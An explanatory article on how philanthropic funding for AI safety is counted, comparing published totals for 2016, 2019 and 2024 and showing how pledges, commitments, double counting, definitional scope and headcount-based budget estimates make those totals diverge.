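# How Philanthropic Funding for AI Safety Is Added Up, and Where the Totals Go Wrong

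## What a funding total measures

Philanthropic funding for AI safety is money that individuals and foundations give for work on reducing the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. This work includes technical research on keeping AI systems under human control, policy research, advocacy and the training of new researchers. Most of the money comes from a few very rich donors and passes through at least one adviser or grantmaking fund before anyone spends it. No official body publishes a yearly total. Charities, funders and volunteers have published totals of $6.56m for 2016, about $40m for 2019 and $111.2m for 2024, but they did not all count the same things.

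### Which money belongs in the total

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, define the field as the actors and organisations that seek to mitigate extreme AI risks "through and with private philanthropy". They distinguish it from AI ethics, which concentrates on bias, transparency and accountability. The two fields overlap, since people in both are concerned with misinformation, privacy and independent auditing. A grant for auditing AI systems could therefore count towards either field, and whoever adds up the grants has to decide which.

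The definition excludes government grants and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, both of which are large. The UK government announced £100m for its Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, updated in January 2025, estimates that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture together spend about $32m a year on safety research, with a range of $19m to $54m. McAleese multiplied guessed team sizes by salaries and doubled the result for overheads. A forum analysis, *A genealogy of AI safety*, claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. If that is right, a total that combines the two is more than double the philanthropic part.

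Whether funding counts as philanthropic depends on whose money it is. Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest grantmaker, once granted $30m to OpenAI, and that grant was philanthropy regardless of what OpenAI later became. Open Philanthropy also supplied $5m of the $20m that the US National Science Foundation planned to spend on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, so a quarter of that government programme was philanthropic money. Company grants to outsiders are harder to classify. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10m for researchers outside the company, which was a private gift but came from a firm with a commercial interest in the results. A careful compiler lists such grants separately.

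### From donor to spending

A dollar might start with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They are the primary donors, meaning that the money comes from their own wealth. They give through a foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Staff at Coefficient Giving, an adviser and funder that the couple co-founded, look for grants to make. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

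According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator finds a possible recipient, typically spends one to three months asking about the work and the budget, and writes up the case for senior staff. If they approve, Coefficient formally recommends the grant to a body that can legally make it. According to Coefficient's *Our Structure*, that body may be a donor-advised fund (an account at a sponsoring charity, from which the donor recommends grants), the Good Ventures Foundation, or one of Coefficient's own giving entities. That body runs its own checks and then pays the grant.

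Suppose the dollar goes to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which received $3.1m from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2023. The LTFF was a regranter, meaning it collected donations and passed them on as its own grants. Its median grant for AI safety was $25,000. One such grant supports a researcher for six months of independent work. She is the final recipient, and the dollar pays for AI safety work only when she spends it on her rent and computing bills. By then it has appeared in both Coefficient's and the LTFF's lists of grants, so anyone who adds the two lists together counts it twice.

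A lot of money goes straight from a foundation to an established research group. Some donors use an adviser that only recommends grants, and they pay from their own accounts, so their money never passes through a fund. A recipient can also get money by different routes over time. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes how four people, each with a budget to give away through its online platform, gave $143,000 to a new research group called Timaeus in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, which received $160m from Coefficient.

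### The main funders

Six of the field's best-known funders play different parts in moving the money.

- Coefficient Giving is the largest funder by a wide margin. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that it supports.
- Good Ventures is the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and the main source of the money that Coefficient directs.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), founded in 2019, organises grant rounds in which part-time recommenders propose grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has paid for most of them.
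- The LTFF started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and closed in August 2026. A new Transformative AI Fund has taken its place.
- Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, is mainly a donor adviser to wealthy clients, though it also runs funds of its own.
- Manifund, founded in 2023, runs the platform on which donors fund projects directly or hand budgets to regranters.

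The funders differ enormously in size. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of who funds what, gives 2025 figures of $409m for Coefficient, $60m for Longview, $35m for SFF, $6m for Manifund itself and $1.2m for the LTFF. A 10% error in the Coefficient figure would be about $41m, more than everything SFF gave.

Money listed under different funders' names can also come from the same person. In SFF's main round of 2026, Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder and put up $29.03m of the $63.13m that SFF recommended, so some of his money now appears under SFF's name. Lifetime totals also overlap. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed more than $4bn to all causes since 2014, while Stanford's account credits Moskovitz and Tuna with more than $5bn through Good Ventures. Most of this is the same money, so adding the two totals would count it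 twice.

### Five points at which to count

A compiler can record a gift at any of five moments.

A pledge is a public statement of intent to give, with no named recipient. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, pledged €50m in September 2026 over "three to seven years", or roughly €7m to €17m a year. Some pledges are never paid. Jed McCaleb's foundation, the Navigation Fund, once announced $20m a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that this "seems to have not materialized".

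A recommendation is a grantmaker's advice that a donor make a particular grant, which the donor may refuse. This matters more for some funders than others. At Coefficient, over 99.5% of the grants that senior staff conditionally approve receive funding, so counting approvals gives nearly the same number as counting grants. SFF's numbers are less settled. SFF published its 2026 recommendations on 30 September, publicly withdrew one on 3 October, and by the middle of that month had revised the total down from $64.58m to $63.13m.

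A commitment is a grant agreed with a named recipient, often for several years. In 2025, Coefficient committed $25.6m over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation.

Disbursement is the payment itself. In 2024, Coefficient's median time from approval to payment was 22 days for US non-profits other than universities, 50 days for US universities and 76 days for foreign universities. At that pace, a foreign university whose grant Coefficient approves in late October will probably receive the money in the next calendar year.

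Expenditure comes last, when the final recipient pays salaries and bills. It can trail the award by years.

The amounts pledged, recommended, granted, paid and spent can differ widely. Suppose that in January a donor pledges $40m over four years. That year her adviser recommends grants worth $12m. She turns down one of $2m and signs the other two, which give $6m to a research institute in three equal yearly instalments and $4m to a regranter immediately. By December the institute has received $2m and spent $1.5m of it. The regranter has received its $4m and passed $3m to small projects, which have spent $1m.

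| Counting point | Figure for the year | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | $40m | The sum the donor announced |
| Recommendation | $12m | Everything the adviser proposed |
| Commitment | $10m | $6m to the institute, $4m to the regranter |
| Disbursement | $6m | $2m to the institute, $4m to the regranter |
| Expenditure | $2.5m | $1.5m by the institute, $1m by the small projects |

All five figures are defensible measures of what the donor gave that year, and the largest is sixteen times the smallest. A compiler who added the donor's payments from one list to the regranter's grants from another would get a sixth figure, $9m, which counts $3m twice.

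Much of the spread comes from timing. Over the life of the two grants, the $10m that the donor signed will all be paid and, apart from the regranter's running costs, spent. The other $30m of the pledge may never become grants. In a growing field, the timing gap persists because each year's new commitments are larger than the old ones that recipients are still spending. Annual commitments will then exceed annual expenditure year after year, even if both are counted correctly.

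Totals for real funders vary in the same way, though they usually also differ in scope. For 2025, Coefficient's public database lists $324.3m under its main AI fund. Manifund's $409m total also includes a second Coefficient fund, for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient has said it committed $351m that year to technical AI safety, security and field-building.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2025 round also has several totals. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the organisers had expected $10m to $20m but recommended $34.33m. They expected $34.92m to go out in all, including $0.59m already distributed in faster grants that were not part of the final recommendations. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a tally on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the AI share at 86%.

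### The published totals

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) is the earliest well-known estimate. It gives $1.75m for 2014, $3.28m for 2015 and $6.56m for 2016, and forecasts $10.5m for 2017. These totals add up organisations' budgets, matched as closely as the author could manage to when the work was done, and they cover safety researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The 2016 figure is therefore an estimate of spending from all sources, including companies.

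*How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimates that effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work to where they do the most good, put $40m into AI in 2019, out of a total of $416m. It was published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within the movement. The estimate starts from Open Philanthropy's grants database. Because those grants were lumpy and often ran for three years or more, it averages each cause over 2017 to 2019, with some minor adjustments. For all other donors to long-term causes and to the movement itself, it uses a guess of $30m a year, based on a rough tally of medium-sized donors and divided among causes by impression. It deliberately excludes donors who did not give "under the banner of effective altruism".

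The author called the results "extremely rough" and had not checked them with the people involved. The $30m guess is about a quarter of the roughly $120m that the table assigns to AI, biosecurity, other catastrophic risks, other long-term work and the movement itself, so a bad guess could change the AI figure by several million dollars. The $40m for AI is a three-year average, so if giving was rising, it is closer to the figure for 2018 and too low for 2019. A later 80,000 Hours profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, gives around $50m for 2020.

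McAleese's $111.2m for 2024 is a sum of grants, taken mostly from funders' own databases. Some of the money is not philanthropic: $10m from the National Science Foundation, $9.9m from OpenAI's programme for outside researchers and $3m from the AI Safety Fund, which an association of AI companies set up. Without those three items, the total is $88.3m. A reader's table in the comments under the same survey had projected $189m for the same year. It included $30m for the AI companies' own work and $20m for the UK taskforce, and it assumed that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit with a very large cryptocurrency donation to spend, would give away $30m. McAleese later estimated $5m for the institute.

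The three best-known totals suggest that funding grew sixfold between 2016 and 2019 and then not quite threefold by 2024, but neither rate means much because the totals measure different things. The 2016 total is spending by organisations, including company teams. The 2019 total is an average of grants from one movement's donors, and the 2024 total is a single year's awards, with a government agency and several companies added. Funding certainly grew over the whole period, since no plausible correction would reduce $111m to $7m, but the apparent slowdown after 2019 could come entirely from the changes of method. Comparisons within one compiler's work are more reliable. The Centre for Effective Altruism used the same method for 2014 and 2016, and its figures support the claim that spending nearly quadrupled between those years, though its industry numbers were rough guesses.

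The largest current total is cumulative. Manifund's Trace database, launched in August 2026, covered $3.5bn of AI safety funding by 1 November, in grants dating back to 2007. Its sources include the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Manifund enters its own best guesses for funders that do not report their giving.

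## Adding up donors' grants

The quickest way to estimate a year's funding is a top-down tally, which adds up the main funders' grants. McAleese's survey contains the best-known one, a nine-line table that totals $111.2m for 2024. The method has six steps, all but the last of which involve judgement: list the funders, collect their grants, decide which grants count as AI safety, remove overlaps, assign the grants to years, and add them up.

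### From a list of funders to a total

Leaving out a funder can distort a total more than any later mistake. When a reader asked why Longview Philanthropy was missing from the 2024 table, McAleese replied that it was a smaller funder and that a lot of its money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy. Manifund puts Longview at $60m for the following year, well ahead of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Unless Longview grew from almost nothing in twelve months, or nearly all its money came from Open Philanthropy, the 2024 table is missing one of its larger entries.

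If a funder has a public database, collecting its grants mostly means downloading them, but for other funders researchers have to guess the amount. For example, Giving What We Can is a community of more than 8,000 people who have promised at least 10% of their lifetime income to charity. Its members gave $22.7m in 2021, about a tenth of it to charities concerned with the long-term future. McAleese guessed that a little under half of that tenth, or $1m a year, went to AI safety.

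McAleese counts work on reducing risks from advanced AI, especially existential ones, and leaves out work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. To avoid counting money twice, McAleese subtracts Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund from Open Philanthropy's figure. One gift can also appear under two funders' names. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) once announced a round of $21.29m that included $9.62m recommended by Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Jaan Tallinn also funded. Listing Lightspeed separately would count the $9.62m twice, so McAleese leaves it in SFF's figure.

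McAleese enters each grant in full in the year of the award. For example, Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant of $11m over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, counts entirely toward 2021. To even out jumps between years, McAleese also calculates a moving average, in which each year's smoothed figure is 0.4 times that year's grants plus 0.6 times the previous year's smoothed figure. A $10m grant therefore adds $4m in its first year, $2.4m in the second and $1.44m in the third. The 0.4 weight comes from the formula 2/(N+1), where N is the number of years to average over, here four. McAleese had used 0.33, which corresponds to five years, until a reader queried the calculation. The $111.2m is a sum without smoothing.

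### McAleese's table for 2024

| Line | Amount | Whose money | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6m | Private | Its grants database |
| SFF | $13.2m | Private | The AI part of a $19.86m round |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | $10.0m | US government, with a private contribution | Half of a two-year, $20m programme |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9m | Company | A programme announced at $10m |
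| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | $5.0m | Private | An estimate from the programmes it announced |
| LTFF | $4.0m | Private | The AI part of $5.4m |
| AI Safety Fund | $3.0m | AI companies | A fund announced at $10m |
| Manifund | $1.5m | Private | Not explained |
| Other | $1.0m | Private | A catch-all for smaller funders |
| **Total** | **$111.2m** | | |

Open Philanthropy accounts for 57% of the total, so the table depends heavily on one funder's database. McAleese marks the line for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as uncertain because FLI had not yet published a summary of its 2024 grants. FLI's *2024 Grants* only partly fills the gap, because it "highlights some" of the grants to institutions and refers readers to separate pages for those made through calls for proposals. FLI also took part in an SFF round on computer chips with built-in controls, so anyone compiling a total has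 to check that those grants aren't counted under both FLI and SFF.

The $88.3m left after removing the government and company lines could be a little low, because the NSF line included money from Open Philanthropy. That contribution comes to $2.5m a year if spread evenly, and it should be added back unless the Open Philanthropy line already includes it.

OpenAI's grants are harder to sort, because a nonprofit controlled the company and made grants of its own. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), the nonprofit paid out about $7.6m in 2024. This included $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for superalignment research (OpenAI's term for work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people) and $1m to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, probably the same AI Safety Fund that McAleese lists. A compiler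 who sorts money by who legally gave it would count that $1.95m as charitable. The nonprofit can't have paid for all $9.9m of that year's Fast Grants, since it paid out less than that for all purposes. With both adjustments, the private total rises to about $93m.

### A projection of $189m for the same year

The table that a reader posted under McAleese's survey, before the 2024 data existed, came to $77.8m more than McAleese later counted.

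| Line | Reader's projection | McAleese's count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | $30m | $5m | +$25m |
| UK taskforce | $20m | – | +$20m |
| AI companies | $30m | $12.9m | +$17.1m |
| Open Philanthropy | $80m | $63.6m | +$16.4m |
| Tallinn (reader) or SFF (McAleese) | $20m | $13.2m | +$6.8m |
| NSF | $5m | $10m | −$5m |
| LTFF | $2m | $4m | −$2m |
| Smaller sources | $2m | $2.5m | −$0.5m |
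| **Total** | **$189m** | **$111.2m** | **+$77.8m** |

Government and company money accounts for $32.1m of the difference. The reader guessed $20m for the UK taskforce because it wasn't clear how many years the government's £100m would cover. McAleese left the taskforce out but kept the NSF, so the table includes US government spending but not the UK's. The two company figures don't overlap, because the reader counted what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, while McAleese counted their grants to outsiders.

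Without those lines the projection is $134m, against McAleese's $88.3m. More than half of the remaining gap comes from FLI. The reader started from a cryptocurrency donation of about $600m, assumed that FLI could get $300m out of it, and divided by ten years. Another commenter assumed that FLI would give away 10% of more than $500m each year, or at least $50m. A third doubted that FLI would give anywhere near $30m a year. Dividing an endowment by a number of years shows what a foundation could afford to give, but the foundation may lack the staff, the plans or the wish to give that much.

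The $80m figure for Open Philanthropy was a projection from past grants. It would have required 74% growth in a year from McAleese's 2023 estimate of about $46m, but the actual increase was 38%. The LTFF figures differ mostly because of bookkeeping. The reader left out the money the fund received from Open Philanthropy, while McAleese kept it in the LTFF figure and deducted it from Open Philanthropy's.

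### Deciding which grants count

A compiler can count everything a funder gives, classify each grant separately, or apply a percentage to the funder's total.

Counting every grant works for a programme with a single purpose, such as the Superalignment Fast Grants, but it overstates AI safety funding when a foundation has several purposes. Observer reports that OpenAI's nonprofit gave $40.5m to 208 community organisations in 2025. Manifund enters $0 for the foundation that year, because none of that money was for AI safety. The foundation says it will invest at least $1bn in 2026, and Manifund expects $250m of it to count as AI safety funding. Even the foundation's "AI resilience" programme extends to natural biological threats, so its name isn't enough to show that all its grants should count. FLI's list has the same problem on a smaller scale. Most of the 2024 grants it describes concern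 AI, but one supports a project on long-term leadership run by The Elders, a group of public figures founded by Nelson Mandela.

For funders that support several causes, Manifund counts only the grantmaking focused on AI safety. It doesn't seem to have done this for SFF. The $35m in its table matches the $34.92m that SFF expected to pay out in its whole 2025 round, which included biosecurity and other causes. The AI part would be about $30m.

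Classifying each grant separately is more accurate if the funder says what the grant is for, but often it doesn't. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) gives the purpose of nearly every grant as general support, so the compiler has to classify the organisation instead. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on AI, biosecurity and policy for extreme risks in general, received $1.08m in that round. A compiler could add the full $1.08m to the AI total, $0.36m if the grant is split equally among the three areas, or nothing if the total includes only organisations that work mainly on AI.

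Totals vary with who sorts the grants. McAleese found $13.2m of AI safety in SFF's 2024 round, two thirds of the total. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* also roughly sorted the 2024 round, using a slightly larger version of the list, and put $14.99m under AI. That figure is probably too low, because about $2.7m was left without a definite cause, including $54,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. The two figures differ by about $2m on a round of $20m, which is tolerable for a funder of SFF's size. The same proportion of Open Philanthropy's line would be about $6m.

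When a fund makes hundreds of small grants, analysts usually apply a percentage to its total. McAleese estimated that two thirds of the LTFF's grants in 2023 were for AI safety, or $4.3m out of $6.67m. But percentages go out of date. The AI share was only about half over the fund's whole life up to then, while McAleese's figures imply 74% for 2024. Applying the lifetime share to the $5.4m the fund granted in 2024 would give $2.7m instead of $4m.

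*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* combines classification with a range. Its author looked at the websites of all 89 recommended organisations and assigned each to one or two causes. The minimum for AI includes only organisations that the author was confident worked mainly or entirely on AI. The maximum adds the full grants of those that also work on something else. The best estimate is halfway between:

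- Minimum: $28.17m, or 82% of the round
- Maximum: $30.62m, or 89%
- Midpoint: $29.40m, or 86%

Taking the midpoint means assuming that half of each mixed organisation's grant pays for AI work. Since the mixed grants total only $2.46m, a wrong assumption can't move the AI figure by more than $1.23m either way. A bigger risk is that the author put an organisation in the wrong group. The author claims no special knowledge of most of the grantees, but would be "extremely surprised" if corrections moved any cause's share by more than a few percentage points.

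The author also considered only what each organisation had done in the previous two years, because many had recently turned to AI. This is sensible for a single year's total, but it affects comparisons over time. When a group that once studied nuclear war moves into AI, its grant starts to count as AI safety funding even if the donor gives the same amount to the same people. Part of the growth in a top-down tally can therefore come from grantees changing their work.

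A funder's own categories can be a poor guide to the subject of the work. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund let applicants ask for consideration on grounds of fairness, freedom or both, and their choices show which evaluators they hoped to interest. Applications that mentioned fairness accounted for $14.31m of the fund's recommendations. A compiler who took "fairness" to mean work on bias and discrimination would remove over 40% of the round from the total. But the fairness evaluators' recommendations included $170,000 for FAR AI, which does technical safety research, and $318,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

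### Moving the boundary

McAleese describes the field as research, but the figures also include grants for other work. A generous count of the technical research groups in SFF's 2024 round comes to about $6m, so more than half of the $13.2m must have gone to policy, advocacy and training. The largest AI grant in the round, $1.62m, went to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy organisation. MATS Research, which trains new researchers, received $639,000. Counting only technical research would lower the SFF figure by about $7m, and would lower Open Philanthropy's too.

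Widening the definition has a much larger effect. In October 2025, Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations, announced $500m over five years. It opened a $10m call for grants in September 2026. The *Open Call for Proposals* (Humanity AI, 2026) lists the eligible subjects as education, labour and the economy, and the humanities, arts and culture. McAleese's definition explicitly excludes AI's effect on jobs, and hardly anything else in the call would qualify. But the call is also open to projects on how communities can shape the way AI "is built, governed, and used", so a compiler who counts all AI governance would have to include some of the call's grants.

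To show the scale, suppose the initiative had been running in 2024 and had given away $100m, a fifth of its announced total. Suppose also that a quarter of its grants concerned governance, a share invented for this example.

| What counts as AI safety | Change | Private total for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research only (SFF line adjusted) | −$7m | $81m |
| McAleese's selection | – | $88m |
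| The same, plus Humanity AI's governance grants | +$25m | $113m |
| The same, plus all of Humanity AI | +$100m | $188m |

Including a single programme on present-day effects would more than double the total. Other foundations also fund work on bias, privacy and employment, so a complete count under the widest definition would be larger still. The treatment of present-day harms can change the total by $100m, compared with $1m or $2m for disagreements over individual SFF grantees. The first thing to check when comparing two published totals is therefore whether both include such work.

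The table's last two rows also use a different kind of figure. Humanity AI's $100m a year is a five-year pledge divided by five, while McAleese's figures are mostly grants. The September call alone would add $10m, but only once the initiative had chosen the recipients.

### What grant lists catch and miss

A top-down tally suits this field because a few donors supply most of the known money. Open Philanthropy and SFF account for 87% of McAleese's private total, and both list each grant publicly, so anyone who doubts a figure can look up the recipients and reclassify them. The data also arrive quickly enough that McAleese had a figure for 2024 by January 2025.

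Adding up grants can miss some of them, because a funder's best-known list may be incomplete. McAleese took the 2024 figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) from its main round. SFF's *Initiative Committee*, which approaches recipients itself rather than taking applications, lists another 28 gifts from Tallinn that year, totalling $16.6m. At least $9.8m of this went to work that is plainly about AI safety, including $4m for a programme at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and $1.3m for the Center for AI Safety. Adding the $9.8m would raise the private total from $88.3m to $98.1m. It would also bring Tallinn's known AI giving to $23m, so the reader's $20m was too low, although it looked too high against McAleese's count.

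The two lists together don't include everything Tallinn gave. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reported $51m of "endpoint grants" for the year across all causes, plus $2m for administration and software. SFF's main round and the committee's gifts total $36.5m. If all three figures use the same rule for which year a grant belongs to, about $14.5m is on neither list, and it is unclear how much of that was for AI.

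A more thorough search would find some of these missing grants, but funders' lists of grants leave out other money that can pay for AI safety work. For example, a research institute may earn fees from government contracts, receive small donations directly from the public, or draw on reserves from earlier years.

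## Adding up organisations' budgets

A bottom-up sum starts with the organisations that do the work, so it can include income that doesn't appear in a large funder's grant list. The compiler lists the organisations, finds what each spent that year, estimates how much of that went on AI safety, subtracts the part not funded by philanthropy, and adds up the rest.

### The calculation

Suppose the field consists of three organisations.

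| Organisation | Spending | Share on AI safety | AI safety spending | Other income used for it | Philanthropic spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research institute | $10m | 100% | $10m | $2m | $8m |
| Think tank | $4m | 50% | $2m | $0.5m | $1.5m |
| Training programme | $1m | 20% | $0.2m | – | $0.2m |
| **Total** | **$15m** | | **$12.2m** | **$2.5m** | **$9.7m** |

The think tank and the training programme work only partly on AI, so the compiler prorates their budgets, counting only the part that goes to AI. The result depends on whether the compiler prorates by number of projects or by spending. If two of the think tank's four projects concern AI, prorating by projects counts half of its $4m budget, or $2m. But if those two projects cost $3m, prorating by spending counts $3m. An outsider can usually count the projects on an organisation's website but can't see what each one costs.

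The compiler should subtract other income, such as fees from government contracts, only if it paid for AI work. If the think tank earned its $0.5m by advising on pandemics, the compiler shouldn't subtract it, and $2m of the think tank's spending counts as philanthropic.

### From spending to donations

The $9.7m is what the three organisations spent out of donations, which may differ from what donors gave them that year. Whatever an organisation takes in and doesn't spend goes into its reserves. If it spends more than it takes in, the reserves shrink. The two methods are therefore linked by an identity:

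**donations received = spending − other income + change in reserves**

The research institute spent $10m and earned $2m. If its reserves rose by $3m, it must have received $10m − $2m + $3m = $11m in donations. If they fell by $3m, donors gave $5m, although the institute did the same amount of work.

In the first case, if the other two organisations' reserves didn't change, donors gave $12.7m for AI safety, and a complete top-down tally of payments would show the same amount. If the two methods still disagree after this correction, the cause may be a mistake or a donor who publishes nothing. The correction works only if every figure follows the same accounting rule. For example, if the institute records a three-year grant in full when the donor signs it, its donations and reserves both jump in the first year, while the donor's accounts may show only the first payment.

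Reserves can change a lot in one year. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more to Epoch, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. The list shows $8.57m from Coefficient Giving in March and April 2025, and $26.07m in 2026, including a $22.7m grant dated October. If that grant pays for two years of work, Epoch will spend about $2.8m of it by the end of December and carry $19.9m into the next year. A bottom-up sum of 2026 spending would then leave out most of the grant, which is the largest on the list.

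Hiring can also hold spending below donations. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, has struggled to find enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

Other income can be large too. Ought, a non-profit research group, turned its main product, Elicit, into a separate company in 2023. A commenter on *AI safety ecosystem research notes*, a 2026 forum post, used an AI model to go through Ought's tax filings, and put its lifetime spending at about $10m and its cash from selling Elicit shares at $8m. If Ought had received the $8m in one year, spent $1m and saved the rest, the identity would give 1 − 8 + 7 = 0, so donors would have given nothing that year. A compiler who assumed that donations funded all its spending would report $1m in donations.

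### The 2017 estimate

Seb Farquhar compiled the Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate, published in February 2017. He counted self-described AI safety projects and others that people in the field told him were focused on AI safety. This left out mainstream computer science on related problems, such as verifying that software behaves as intended, and all work on near-term AI policy. For organisations that worked only partly on AI safety, he estimated the relevant share from their mix of projects.

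In 2014 nearly all the spending came from two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes. Farquhar's breakdown, in millions of dollars, was:

| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
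| Technical, companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical, non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.26, incomplete |
| **Total** | **1.75** | **3.28** | **6.56** | **9.09** |

The non-profit figures are the most reliable. MIRI's budget of $1.75m made up nearly all of the non-profit technical total for 2016.

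The university figures came mostly from a funder's grant list, so this part of the bottom-up sum is a small top-down tally. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* awarded $6.5m to 37 researchers in its first round. Farquhar used an assumed spending schedule to spread the money over the following years, so none of it appears under 2015.

The company figures are the weakest. Farquhar asked some of the researchers, and people outside the companies, how much time went on safety, and assumed that each researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. The $1.6m estimate for the companies would therefore pay for 5.3 researchers for a full year. Farquhar put Google DeepMind's team at three or four full-time equivalents at the end of 2016, with another 0.5 to 1.5 at OpenAI and Google Brain, but most of DeepMind's team had only just arrived. The estimate therefore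 looks more like the cost of employing the end-of-2016 teams for a year than what the companies spent in 2016.

Without companies, the totals for 2014 to 2016 are $1.75m, $2.58m and $4.96m, so spending grew by a factor of 2.8 over the period, compared with 3.7 when companies are included. Some of the growth in company spending didn't reflect extra work, because several researchers had moved to companies from non-profits. Farquhar estimated that someone who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI could cost about ten times as much in his figures while doing the same research.

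The Centre for Effective Altruism published the estimate with a long list of caveats. Farquhar thought he might have missed organisations, miscategorised some grants, or counted some regranted money twice. He called the 2017 figures "a very loose guess", since he hadn't asked the new research centres how fast they could hire. Those figures also left out Yoshua Bengio's planned centre and the Future of Life Institute's next round of grants. The estimate is inconsistent in at least one place, giving the 2016 growth in strategy budgets as about 20% in the text but 61% in the table.

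### Two totals for 2017

Farquhar's headline forecast for 2017 is $10.5m, but an earlier version of McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites it as about $9m. Farquhar's table totals $9.09m, with the 2017 entry for rationality training still "tbd". The $10.5m comes from his pie charts, for which he assumed that the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs courses on clear thinking, would spend $1m. That assumption explains all but about $0.4m of the difference.

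Farquhar thought $1m was probably too low, because the center had already spent $920,000 in 2015. But the table lists nothing under rationality for 2015 and only $40,000 for 2016. Using the $10.5m therefore compares a year that includes the center with years that almost entirely exclude it. Growth from 2016 to 2017 would be 60% with the $10.5m and 39% with the $9.09m. Both growth rates rest on forecasts that Farquhar made when 2017 had barely begun.

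### Estimating a budget from headcount

When an organisation publishes no budget, a compiler can estimate it by multiplying the number of staff, the average salary and the ratio of total expenses to wages, as McAleese did for the AI companies. The ratio accounts for payroll taxes, insurance and pensions, which typically add about 30% to salaries, and for offices, travel, events and computing.

McAleese found very different ratios in two organisations' tax returns: 1.6 at MIRI and 3.3 at Redwood Research, which does technical safety research. He settled on 2 as a rule of thumb. At an assumed salary of $150,000, the choice has these effects:

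| Ratio | Source | 20 staff | 860 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | MIRI | $4.8m | $206m |
| 2.0 | McAleese's rule of thumb | $6.0m | $258m |
| 3.3 | Redwood Research | $9.9m | $426m |

The last column is a rough estimate for the whole field. A rough count from websites put staff at AI safety organisations at the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time employees in September 2025. About 110 worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and about 135 at government bodies, which leaves roughly 860. Some of those worked at start-ups funded by investors, so 860 is still too many for a philanthropic total.

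Manifund puts 2025 giving by Coefficient, the field's largest funder, at $409m. The field's estimated spending is about half that amount if MIRI's ratio is used. Redwood's ratio gives a total slightly above $409m, so other donors could have funded only a little of the spending. Multi-year grants and rising reserves could explain a large gap between giving and spending, but ratios from two organisations are not enough to estimate its size.

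Advocacy groups may need a higher ratio still, since they also pay for advertising and campaigns. *AI safety ecosystem research notes* lists Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, with 34 employees and a budget of probably more than $20m a year. If each employee earned $150,000, wages would total $5.1m and the ratio would be at least 3.9. The rule of thumb would put the group's budget at $10.2m, about half the actual amount if the $20m figure is correct.

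A headcount estimate can also show whether a reported grant is likely to cover just one year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36m grant from Coefficient. Redwood had about ten staff in 2025. If they earned an average of $200,000, its own ratio of spending to salaries gives spending of $6.6m a year, and the grant would last five and a half years. Either the grant covers several years or Redwood is going to grow a lot. A compiler who entered $36m as one year's budget would probably overstate Redwood's spending by a wide margin.

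The headcount can be even less certain than the ratio. McAleese guessed that Anthropic had 10 to 40 safety staff when it employed 164 people. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, published in 2026, and found 119. Anthropic replied that this was too low. At McAleese's cost of $600,000 per person, 10 to 40 staff cost $6m to $24m, and 119 cost $71m. Some of the increase is real growth, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

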